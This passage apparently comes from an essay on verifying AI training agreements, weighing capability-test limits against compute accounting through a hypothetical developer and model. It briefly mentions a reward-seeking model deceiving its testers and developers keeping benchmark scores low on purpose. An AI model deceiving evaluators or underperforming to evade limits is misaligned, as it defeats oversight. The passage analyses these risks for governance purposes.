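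An ability limit also wouldn't prevent everything a training rule is meant to prevent. Dunmore could still secretly turn a copy of W into a capable agent after W passes, so compute accounting would remain necessary. A score also doesn't show why a model behaves as it does. Two models could both score 15% even if only one of them seeks reward. That difference is the main concern for Cohen and colleagues, who fear what a reward-maximizing agent would do once it became capable enough to deceive its testers.

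The parties would also have to keep revising the limit. Better pretraining might push permitted tools' scores above 20%. Developers could also train on tasks resembling the benchmark, or avoid such tasks to keep scores low.

Ability tests may be more useful for deciding what to investigate than for defining a violation. Suppose Dunmore's declared fine-tuning set contains no tool use, yet W can debug software for hours. That skill might have come from pretraining text, but the verifier would have good reason to re-run the last segments before W and find out who wrote the fine-tuning data.
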